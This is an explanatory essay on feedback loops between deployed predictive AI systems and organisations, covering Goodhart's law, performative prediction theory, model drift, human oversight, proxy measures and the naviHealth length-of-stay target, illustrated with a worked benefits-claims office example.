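# Feedback loops between deployed AI systems and the organisations that use them

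## What the loop is and what it means to lose oversight of it

A feedback loop occurs when an AI system's outputs change the data, measures or decisions that later shape the system. Organisations usually keep changing an AI system, and the work around it, after deploying it. Managers count the system's correct outputs, adjust its settings, install new versions from the supplier, move staff to wherever the system sends work, and use its figures in staff targets. These actions change the organisation, so the next count reflects different conditions. The deployed system includes the AI model, its settings, the screen that staff look at and the feeds that supply its data, and a change in any of these can alter the outputs.

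### One turn of the cycle

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a loop at an early stage in the chassis division of a German car manufacturer. The division was introducing predictive maintenance software, which monitored sensor readings from machines and issued a warning when a reading crossed a threshold. The plant operator then had to walk to the machine to check it, and could repair it before it broke. Many warnings turned out to be false, so operators pooled them and decided which ones deserved a prompt visit. When a warning proved unfounded, or a machine broke down without one, operators and specialists reconsidered the thresholds. Besides running the plant, operators took on new duties, including keeping a written record of what they did about each warning. Those records would help with later warnings and provide material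 for improving a machine-learning version of the software.

If the division counted false alarms again now, the new count would not measure the same thing as the old one. The thresholds have moved, the operators no longer treat every warning alike, and the records reflect the operators' choices as well as the state of the machines. Herrmann's account rests on company documents and four interviews, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to car plants.

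As an invented example, a benefits claims office receives 20,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 (5%) contain an error. Its investigators have time to check 1,000 claims, so a model scores every claim and they check the 1,000 with the highest scores. Of those, 300 (30%) contain an error, so the office misses the other 700 errors. Checking 1,000 claims at random would find about 50 errors, so the score is plainly useful. (The office also finds 30% of all errors, but the two percentages match only because the number of checks equals the number of errors, and they differ below.) The office has publicly committed itself to accurate payment and equal treatment, and anyone judging the system should judge it by these stated values.

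In one turn of the office's loop, the model's score determines which claims investigators check. At the end of the quarter, the manager reports the hit rate, which is the share of checks that find an error. The supplier adjusts the model based on the findings. The manager moves two investigators to the type of claim that produced the most hits, raises the team's target, and adds questions to the form for that type of claim. The next quarter's claims therefore arrive on a changed form, are scored by the adjusted model, and are checked by a rearranged team.

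Loops can also run through the people a system scores. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which strains the borrower, who then defaults. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it forecasts. If a hospital predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and arranges follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, the prediction looks wrong because the hospital acted on it. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change the outcomes or population they are about.

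### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

The claims office buys its model, so responsibility is split between the office and the model's provider. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, as the claims office does. The office decides who checks what and which figures count, while the provider decides most of what happens inside the model.

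Neither of them can directly observe whether payments are accurate across 20,000 claims. The office instead watches the hit rate as a proxy measure, a quantity people track because the thing that matters is hard to measure. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) dealt with audit in British universities.

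A measure can fail in this way for several reasons. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates four, and each has a plausible form in the claims office:

- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus some noise, so the highest scores go partly to claims where the noise ran high.
- **Extremal:** the relationship between measure and goal changes at the extremes. A score that works on ordinary claims may mean little for very unusual ones.
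- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together without one causing the other. Claims with a missing document may contain more errors, but making people attach the document does not correct the amounts.
- **Adversarial:** somebody games the measure, as when investigators under a target start to log trivial slips as errors.

"Law" is too strong a word, though, because the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the goal and the gap between measure and goal are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the gap. If goal and gap are independent and both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the options with the highest $M$ fades towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the gap follows a power law, so that huge discrepancies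 are much more common, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, that correlation turns negative, and pushing the measure higher makes the goal worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak where further optimisation is merely useless and strong where it does harm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and gap are independent, and add a benign case. With bell curves for both, and a goal that varies more than the gap does, the expected goal keeps rising as the threshold $m$ on the measure goes up:

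$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

Here $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the gap and $c$ their covariance. If the goal's variance is four times the gap's and the two are unrelated, the fraction is 4/5, so about four fifths of each further point on the measure is real improvement. In another of their examples, the gap has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, so the goal's expected value falls to its minimum as the measure rises.

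So a target can be harmless, useless or destructive, and the figure on the manager's report looks equally good in every case. The manager can tell which it is only by examining the goal itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find loops particularly worrying because a system that alters its own surroundings may generate the heavy-tailed gaps that do the damage. A test on a fixed dataset cannot reveal this, because the dataset does not react to the system. Their evidence is a very simplified simulation of a recommender and one user, which shows little more than that the effect is possible.

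### Three changes that look alike

Suppose the office's hit rate drops from 30% to 24%. The model may have got worse, as the manager would naturally conclude, but there are two other possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

The claims may have changed because of something the office did not cause, such as a new benefit rule or a wave of redundancies. The provider built the model on different claims, so the model needs training on the new ones.

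The model may have changed even if the deployer changed nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a test in September 2025 in which four language models played venture investors and received the same pitch from founders who differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under the same dated name, but with identical prompts its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths as strong as before. Facchini calls a change behind a constant model name "version drift" and the replacement or removal of a model "product drift". The 2025 run did not log which model the provider actually served, so version drift is an interpretation of the fourth model's result, not an established cause.

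A deployer would have trouble answering such a question from public information. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation, and only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Providers can also change the instructions, filters or routing around a model without changing the model itself.

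Or the work around the model may have changed. Suppose the clerks who receive claims have noticed which errors the investigators keep finding and have begun to correct them at the counter. Errors fall from 1,000 a month to 800. The investigators now find 240 errors in their 1,000 checks, a hit rate of 24%, but those 240 are 30% of all errors, the same share as before. More people are also getting the right payment, so the lower hit rate is not a reason to order a new model.

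Changes in the work are the easiest to overlook, and some evidence suggests that they matter most. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, chosen because their parameters, thresholds and intended use stayed fixed. Even so, all four moved away from the performance they had shown in validation. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the event occurs, often slipped before the systems got worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Changes in which data were available, and when, were more strongly and consistently associated with the decline than changes in the patient population were. The study measured associations, and four systems in one organisation cannot settle how general these findings are.

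Some effects of a change in the work don't show up in the model's performance figures. *From model failure to system harm* notes that automated triage can reduce the alerts physicians receive while moving the work elsewhere, and that a hospital that monitors only how well the model sorts patients may miss delays and extra workload.

The three changes also cause one another. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts the system itself causes, as when a triage tool changes which patients turn up. If a claims office checks one group heavily, fewer people in that group may apply. In the data this would look like a change in the world, even though the office had caused it.

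### Why the loop should stay

There are two arguments against cutting the loop by freezing the model, forbidding adjustments and keeping the procedures as they are. One is Kopanitsa's result, since the model's surroundings change anyway. The other is that feedback is how these systems improve. The operators in Herrmann's car plant were right to question thresholds that sent them to inspect healthy machines, and they knew things about those machines that no designer knew. *From model failure to system harm* also cites a study of kidney-injury prediction that found drift over time and showed that updating the model could improve performance.

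*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) applies a long-established engineering approach to the upkeep of AI systems. Monitors estimate how far the system has moved from the conditions in which it was validated. A controller then chooses whether to continue, retrain, return to an earlier version, fall back on another method or pass the decision upwards. The paper also warns that systems which influence their own future training data can amplify their own biases, so people must govern, sample and audit the feedback. Herrmann reports a more modest version of this concern. Users' adjustments risked producing decisions that nobody else could follow, and the car maker's managers discussed letting only selected users make changes.

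### How to tell that oversight has gone

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. It separates oversight of single outputs as they appear from "systemic" oversight of how the system behaves over many cases. This distinction matters a great deal for loops because an investigator who rejects a bad score is overseeing only one claim. Even if investigators stayed careful on every claim, which is doubtful, the office could still have nobody watching how the score, the form and the targets change one another from quarter to quarter.

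Oversight, in the practical sense, is the ability of accountable people to see what the system does, judge it, and change or stop it. An outsider can observe its loss by asking for particular things.

One way to test an office's oversight is to ask why a claim scored low in March and an identical one scored high in June. The office passes if someone can produce a dated account of the changes that could have moved the score and say which of them probably did. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title phrase for cases where expert users cannot explain such a difference. Sometimes nobody kept a record of the changes. Sometimes the record sits in another department or in technical files that staff have no time to open, or staff have it but cannot make use of it. Ferrario and Hatherley count changes to data pipelines, thresholds, interfaces and oversight procedures as well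 as changes to the model. They also warn against announcing every change, since that would make the few that matter hard to notice.

The claims office may be paying accurately and treating people equally, as its stated values require, but it has no grounds for saying so. It can report the 300 errors it found but not the 700 it missed, which are known here only because the example stipulates them. A real office that found 300 errors would have no idea whether the total was 400 or 4,000. The office also can't tell from its hit rate whether the score sends investigators to some groups of claimants more than their errors warrant.

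The next question is who can act, and what would happen if they did. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. An organisation that buys a model from a provider can easily end up in this position. Facchini points out that accountability assumes that whoever explains a system also controls it, whereas a deployer must answer for a model that someone else can alter or withdraw. In the provider documents that Facchini examined, the promised notice ranged from zero to six months. The claims manager has the authority to stop using the score, but stopping may be impossible in practice if the office has since let go of the people who knew how to choose claims without it. Going back to last year's model may also be impossible.

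Formal authority is not quite enough either. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to affect what happens, sufficient access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation that runs on targets can easily overlook the last condition. A manager may know that the hit rate no longer tracks accurate payment, and may have every right to suspend the score, but will hesitate if their own performance review depends on the hit rate.

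## Mapping the loop and predicting the effect of retraining

Anyone with the power to change or stop a system needs to know where its outputs go. They can find out by listing every path through which an output returns as an input and recording each path's delay, direction and owner.

### Drawing the map

1. Write down everything the system puts out. In the claims office this means the score on each claim, the list of 1,000 claims to check, and the hit rate in the manager's report.
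2. For each output, ask who does something differently because of it, and follow the consequences until they reach something that the model, the provider or the manager will use later. If they never get there, the output has an effect but there is no loop.
3. Estimate how long the round trip takes.
4. Find the direction by imagining a mistake. Suppose the scores for one type of claim were too high. If the data that came back would make the mistake look right, the path is self-fulfilling. If they would make it look more wrong, the path is self-defeating. Then suppose the scores were too low, because the answer can differ.
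5. Name the person who could change or cut the path. "Nobody" is an acceptable answer.

A self-defeating path can be good, as the counter clerks' corrections are. Engineers use "positive feedback" to mean a loop that amplifies, while other people use it to mean a loop they like. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) therefore prefer to ask whether the system reaches a stable state and whether that state is desirable.

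Their classification makes a good checklist for the second step. It sorts loops by the part of the process that a decision feeds back into:

- A *sampling* loop changes who turns up. If speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and the new training data come from native speakers.
- An *individual* loop changes the people themselves, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions.
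- A *feature* loop changes what the system records about people. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, which counts in the next application.
- An *ML model* loop determines which cases enter the training data. A hiring system gets information only about the candidates whom the firm hired.
- An *outcome* loop changes the outcome before anyone observes it, like the high interest rate that helps to cause a default.

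Some of these effects occur because people react strategically, and Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial. Applicants who know a college's admission rule may study and become better prepared (an individual loop), or they may only get better at the test (a feature loop). The college cannot easily tell from its records which has happened.

A feedback loop can create a bias or remove one. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one of them less interested in the recommended item. Users who got no recommendation left, and new users tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In another run, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, and a feature loop removed that bias because each new click brought the estimate closer to the group's actual interest.

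The five types cover the examples in the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, and they present the scheme as open to extension. An organisation needs to extend it. All five begin with a decision about a person, whereas many paths in an office begin with a figure about the whole system, such as the hit rate, and run through people who may never see an individual claim. Targets, staffing, record-keeping habits and supplier updates all work this way. A map of the claims office might look like this:

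| Path | Delay | Direction | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a heavily checked group stop applying (sampling) | Months to years | Depends on who gives up | Nobody |
| A claimant learns from a check and fills in the next form correctly (individual) | Up to a year | Self-defeating | Nobody |
| Past checks on a claimant raise the next score (feature) | Next claim | Self-fulfilling | Provider |
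| Only checked claims supply training data (ML model) | One quarter | Corrects scores that are too high, hides those that are too low | Provider |
| A check holds up a claim, and the claimant's income changes meanwhile (outcome) | Weeks | Self-fulfilling | Team leader |
| Investigators log trivial slips to reach the hit-rate target (target) | Weeks | Self-fulfilling | Manager |
| Extra investigators read the high-scoring types more closely (staffing) | One quarter | Self-fulfilling | Manager |
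| The form asks more about high-scoring types, so more answers can be wrong (record-keeping) | One quarter | Self-fulfilling | Manager |
| Counter clerks correct familiar errors (working habits) | Weeks | Self-defeating | Head of front office |
| The provider adjusts the model with other offices' data (supplier update) | Irregular | Unknown | Provider |

The manager is responsible for three of the ten paths. Nobody is responsible for the two slowest, and a comparison of one quarter with the next would probably miss both. Several of the paths also affect the number of errors that investigators record for a given type of claim. Some raise it and others lower it, and the map doesn't show what it will be after several rounds of retraining.

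### Retraining as a repeated calculation

The standard theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, written $D(\theta)$: the distribution of data that results when an organisation deploys the model with parameters $\theta$. A model's *performative risk* is its average prediction error on the data it brings about itself:

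$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

Here $Z$ is a case and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for predicting the case badly. Retraining means fitting the next model to the data that the current one produced, deploying it, and repeating the process. A model is *stable* if retraining returns the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

A feedback loop can matter even when nobody games the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet road, which makes the road slow. The paper distinguishes this effect from the manipulation people usually have in mind when they cite Goodhart's law.

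A case with one number shows how retraining behaves. Suppose that investigators who had no forecast would record 10 errors in every 100 housing claims they checked. The model forecasts $\theta$ errors per 100, people respond to the forecast along the paths in the map, and the recorded average becomes $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the net strength of the feedback. If closer reading adds 0.8 and the counter clerks take away 0.3, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. At each retraining, the provider sets $\theta$ to the last recorded average. Starting from a forecast of 10:

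| $\varepsilon$ | Next forecasts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles near 6.7 |
| 1 | 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 each time |
| −1 | 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |
| 1.2 | 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Rises faster and faster |

The resting point is $10/(1-\varepsilon)$. Each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from it by $\varepsilon$, so the forecasts settle only when $\varepsilon$ lies between −1 and 1. In the last row, the forecast reaches 99.3 after five retrainings, then hits the ceiling of 100 errors per 100 claims and stays there. From then on, an error is forecast and found in every claim.

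At a forecast of 20, investigators record 20 errors per 100, but half of those are in the records only because of the forecast. Comparing forecasts with records would not reveal this, because the model looks perfectly calibrated. Closer reading may have uncovered real mistakes, so that more people now get the right payment, or investigators may have logged trivial slips to reach their target while claimants waited weeks for nothing. The equation is the same in both cases. The low resting point of 6.7 is just as ambiguous, because clerks may be fixing errors at the counter or claimants may have learned to hide them. To find out whether 20 is a good outcome, the office has to look at payments, since forecast and record would agree either way.

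### The condition for settling

Real models have many parameters, and Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of the result. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The three constants measure different things:

- $\varepsilon$, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another as if both were heaps of soil.
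- $\beta$, the *smoothness*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. If $\beta$ is large, a small shift in the data can call for a large correction to the model.
- $\gamma$, the *strong convexity*, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If $\gamma$ is large, the best model is sharply defined and a shift in the data doesn't move it far.

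Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the squared error of a single forecast, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the factor is $\varepsilon$, which gives the limit of 1 from the housing claims. Convergence can still be slow when the factor is below 1. At 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance about a thousandfold, but at 0.95 they may leave 60% of it. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

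A stable model need not be optimal. In one of their examples, a case has a feature $x$ equal to +1 or −1, the model predicts a "yes" with probability $\frac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\frac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, then for a case with $x = 1$ the stable model predicts 75%, which is the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%. It is miscalibrated, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its higher forecast moves the true probability further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

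"Optimal" here means having the lowest prediction error once people have responded to the model, and one way to achieve this is to make people more predictable. An office committed to accurate payment and equal treatment has not asked for a model that is optimal in this sense, and could hardly check whether it had one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that anyone can test whether a model is stable by retraining it on its own data, but testing whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, each on the data it would itself have produced. The difference hardly matters when feedback is weak, because stable and optimal models then lie close together, as Perdomo and colleagues prove. But in the worst cases, according to earlier work cited in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a stable model can have the highest performative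 risk of all.

### Strong feedback

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is even slightly above the threshold of 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient method. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly. The result is a worst case for models with many parameters, but no general theorem supports a provider's promise that a few more rounds of retraining will stabilise a strongly self-fulfilling system.

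*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is more optimistic. It assumes that the average outcome is a stable part, which doesn't depend on the model, plus $\beta$ times the prediction, where $\beta$ is the feedback strength (called $\varepsilon$ in the housing example). If the provider adds a penalty $\delta$ for large predictions, each retraining divides the result by $1+\delta$, so a big enough penalty makes the predictions settle however strong the feedback is. With a feedback strength of 1.2 and a penalty of 1, the housing forecast becomes $(10 + 1.2\theta)/2$ at each round and settles at 12.5.

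But the investigators then record 25 errors per 100, twice the forecast. As Hardt says, the ranking can still be right. If every type of claim has the same feedback strength, each forecast is 1.25 times that type's stable part, so the forecasts put the types in the right order. Hardt gives the example of a platform where a click depends 90% on how prominently an item appears and 10% on its quality. Repeated retraining, suitably controlled, still ends up ranking the items by quality. If the platform rescales its predictions to a fixed size after each round, Hardt's bound on the remaining misalignment shrinks by a tenth per retraining, so halving the bound takes seven rounds, or nearly two years of quarterly updates.

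Retraining preserves the ranking of cases when feedback is equally strong for all of them, which is unlikely in a claims office. Suppose housing claims have a stable part of 10 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while childcare claims have a stable part of 12 and a strength of 0.2, perhaps because their forms ask fewer questions. Housing settles at 20 and childcare at 15. Both forecasts match the records exactly, but investigators concentrate on housing claims, which had fewer errors to begin with. If different groups of people make the two types of claim, the office is no longer treating them equally, and it cannot detect this with any measure of forecast accuracy. Hardt's extension to uneven feedback allows for this by giving each case its own scaling factor.

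Hardt also applies the idea to language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round. If the developer also keeps all the old generated text in the pool, the gap shrinks far more slowly. With the same tenth of fresh text in each addition, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Both results assume unlimited data and perfect fitting.

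The most practical part of Hardt's paper is a way to estimate feedback strength from three consecutive versions of a model. The estimate is the second change in the forecast divided by the first. In the housing case, forecasts of 10, 15 and 17.5 give a feedback strength of 2.5/5, or 0.5. The office can then calculate the resting point of 20 without waiting for the forecasts to reach it.

Hardt notes that the method fails when conditions change between versions. Suppose that a new benefit rule raises the stable part from 10 to 12 just before the third version. The forecasts are now 10, 15 and 19.5, which give an estimated feedback strength of 0.9 and a resting point of 60, while the true values are 0.5 and 24. An office using the method should keep the forecast and the recorded average for every version and type of claim, and distrust any estimate that spans a rule change.

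### Cut-offs, delays and other offices

Perdomo and colleagues' condition requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Offices break this condition whenever they act on a cut-off, because the 1,000th claim on the list is checked and the 1,001st is not, however close their scores. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's likelihood of graduating jumps at the predicted score that triggers help.

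With a cut-off, there may be no stable model. Suppose that clerks ask for payslips in advance whenever the forecast error rate is at least one half, that every claim is right if they ask, and that every claim is wrong if they don't. If the forecast is 1, the clerks ask for payslips and there are no errors. The provider retrains the model, the forecast drops to 0, the clerks stop asking, and every claim is wrong again. The next retraining returns the forecast to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. This example adapts a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues.

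Farina and Perdomo get around this without assuming anything about how people respond. The provider trains on all the data so far, not just the latest batch, and the office picks at random among the successive versions. They prove that such a mixture becomes stable for any training method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the payslip example, the forecasts approach one half, but the claims do not stabilise. In any given month they are still all correct or all wrong, so a forecast of one half is always off by one half. Choosing versions at random would also give identical claims different scores, which an office committed to equal treatment would struggle to defend.

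Retraining can also take a long time to stabilise. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the older assumption that a model's influence is weak and smooth "patently false in practice", and observe that organisations often have plenty of data but can replace a model only occasionally. Their new method needs roughly $d \log(1/\text{tolerance})$ deployments, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This is exponentially fewer than earlier methods needed, and in the worst case no method can do much better when the tolerance is small. For a model with 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 90 deployments before constant factors, which would take an office that updates quarterly about 23 years. The office's own loop may stabilise in far fewer deployments than the worst case, but it shouldn't assume that this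 has already happened.

The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, reacts to each model as if it were the first. The delays in the map contradict this assumption and can change the predicted effect of retraining. Suppose the clerks respond to the current housing forecast with a strength of −0.6, and staffing responds to the previous one with a strength of 0.5. The net feedback is −0.1, so the simple formula predicts that the forecast will settle almost at once, near 9.1. With the delay included, the forecast swings around 9.1, and after the first few rounds the swings grow by about 7% with each retraining. An office that adds up its paths without their delays could therefore conclude that it has almost no feedback when its loop is unstable.

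*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys extensions of the framework in which responses develop over time, several models interact, or users lose trust after bad predictions. In all of these, retraining settles under suitable restrictions on the response. Farina and Perdomo drop the restrictions and let the data depend on every past model, but they guarantee only that no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arose, which might have been quite different under another model.

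Other organisations can affect the loop when they share a provider or a population. Farina and Perdomo cite an older condition that, when several organisations retrain at once, the squares of their feedback strengths must sum to less than 1. Three offices with a strength of 0.5 each meet this condition, but a fourth with the same strength brings the sum to 1 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though nothing has changed inside the first three.

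Changes in the outside world also affect the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ comes from a source that the model doesn't affect. That share dilutes the feedback and loosens the condition for settling to $\varepsilon < \gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$. In the runaway housing case, with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the forecast would settle if 40% of the training data came from claims that were handled without using the forecast and still averaged 10 errors per 100. The effective strength would fall to 0.72, and the forecast would settle near 36. The unaffected claims would therefore make the forecast stable but not accurate, since 36 is still far above 10.

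If the outside source changes, the stable model moves too, and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic bound the accumulated extra loss by the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works when outside conditions change slowly, but may fail when they change fast, as they do for a claims office in the middle of a benefit reform.

### Learning from people the system is changing

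Organisations usually try a model on some people before using it on everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what can be learned from such a trial when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the people in the trial behave in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population behaves in ways that make them false. For example, investigators in a pilot branch of the claims office could be so keen on the new tool that they check the claims it flags most closely, and so find errors there. Once every branch uses the tool, clerks and claimants adapt and the predicted errors disappear.

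Rodemann and colleagues work with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. In their example, a job centre predicts who will stay unemployed for long and offers those people training, which helps them find work and so makes the prediction wrong. The larger the share of people the centre sends to training, the weaker the guarantee on how well the model will predict elsewhere. An organisation that wants its system to make a difference therefore faces a trade-off, because the more effect the system has, the less useful its past data are for predicting the future. The trade-off is measurable, since the guarantee depends partly on the share of people in the trial who changed course because of a prediction, and an organisation can try to count them.

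The bound assumes a continuous response, and a strict cut-off for training places would violate that assumption. Like most of the theory, it also assumes that the organisation sees the outcome for everyone in its sample, but the claims office sees outcomes only for the claims selected using the score.

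## Choosing measures and staff targets

The claims office still has to measure something, and a bad measure is hard to spot later because by then it has shaped both the work and the data.

### From stated values to measures

The office can't measure accurate payment or equal treatment directly, so it needs proxies for both. For each proxy, the manager can imagine what an investigator who is two hits short of the target on the last afternoon of the quarter would be tempted to do, and which other figure would get worse if they did it. The office should track that other figure too, from the first day.

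| Proxy measure | How it could improve while the work gets worse | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found per check | Investigators log trivial slips | Average sum of money that a finding corrects |
| Overpayments recovered | Investigators stop looking for underpayments | Underpayments found per 100 checks |
| Claims checked per investigator | Investigators read less of each file | Errors that a colleague finds in the same files |
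| Number of appeals | Staff discourage claimants from appealing | Wrong decisions in a random sample that nobody appealed |

A companion measure works only while nobody has a reason to manipulate it. If the manager adds the average correction to the investigators' targets, the investigators can meet both targets by looking only for large errors, and the office will need a third measure to detect this. It is safer to leave the companion measure out of staff targets and model training, and to have someone outside the team collect it.

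None of these companion measures would reveal unequal treatment. Detecting it requires separate figures for each group of claimants. Suppose half of the office's 20,000 monthly claims come from group A and half from group B, and each group's claims contain the same number of errors. After an update, the model gets better at ranking group A's claims, perhaps because their forms contain more detail, and more of group A's claims reach the top of the list.

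| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with an error | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Checks | 500 | 500 | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 150 | 150 | 320 | 40 |
| Share of errors found | 30% | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| Correct claims checked | 350 | 350 | 480 | 160 |

The office now finds 360 errors instead of 300, so its hit rate has risen from 30% to 36%. But people in group A with correct claims are three times as likely as those in group B to have their claims held up. Underpaid claimants in group B are also worse off, because the office has only an 8% chance of noticing that they are underpaid.

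A real manager would not know that each group had 500 errors. But the manager can easily count the checks on each group, and a move from 500 each to 800 and 200 is reason enough to ask questions. If group A made more errors, some difference in checks would be defensible. The office should decide how large a difference to accept before it sees the figures, because afterwards it will be tempted to defend whatever the model produced.

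### The naviHealth target

A dispute in American health insurance centres on a staff target tied to a prediction. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. When its members leave hospital for rehabilitation in a nursing home, the insurer decides how long to keep paying. In 2020 UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth, which manages this care for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of earlier patients in a database of 6 million.

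Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. They found that in 2022 naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients combined, so ten patients with predictions totalling 100 days could stay 101 days between them. Former employees said that they risked discipline, and possibly dismissal, if they missed the target. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

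There are good reasons to monitor length of stay. As Ross and Herman acknowledge, nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather be at home. Several former employees found the tool helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected to how managers used it.

A margin of 1% is also far too narrow for judging one person. Suppose stays average 17 days, as predicted, but vary with a standard deviation of 8 days. One case manager described to Ross and Herman a caseload of 27 patients at a time, which would mean about 48 completed stays a month. By chance alone, the average stay would exceed the prediction by more than 1% in about 44% of months, however well the case manager worked. Over many thousands of patients, the chance variation nearly disappears, so the same margin could be meaningful for the whole company.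 A naviHealth spokesperson said the target rested on company-wide data, but the documents also listed it among an individual's goals.

### How the target makes the prediction come true

The prediction affected the review schedule before anyone decided about coverage. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date. As that date approached, the case manager either asked for more days or recommended that a physician end coverage. Extra days counted against the case manager's target, and former case managers said that the company refused most requests for them. The physician worked from records that the case manager had assembled. Once coverage ended, the patient had to leave or pay for the stay. If the patient left, the length of stay matched the prediction and made it look accurate.

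If a nursing home objected that a patient wasn't ready to leave, a training document suggested replying that the projection came from similar patients around the country, and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth's spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But a prediction based on an average will be too short for many patients who are sicker than average, and the people treating them are most likely to know it.

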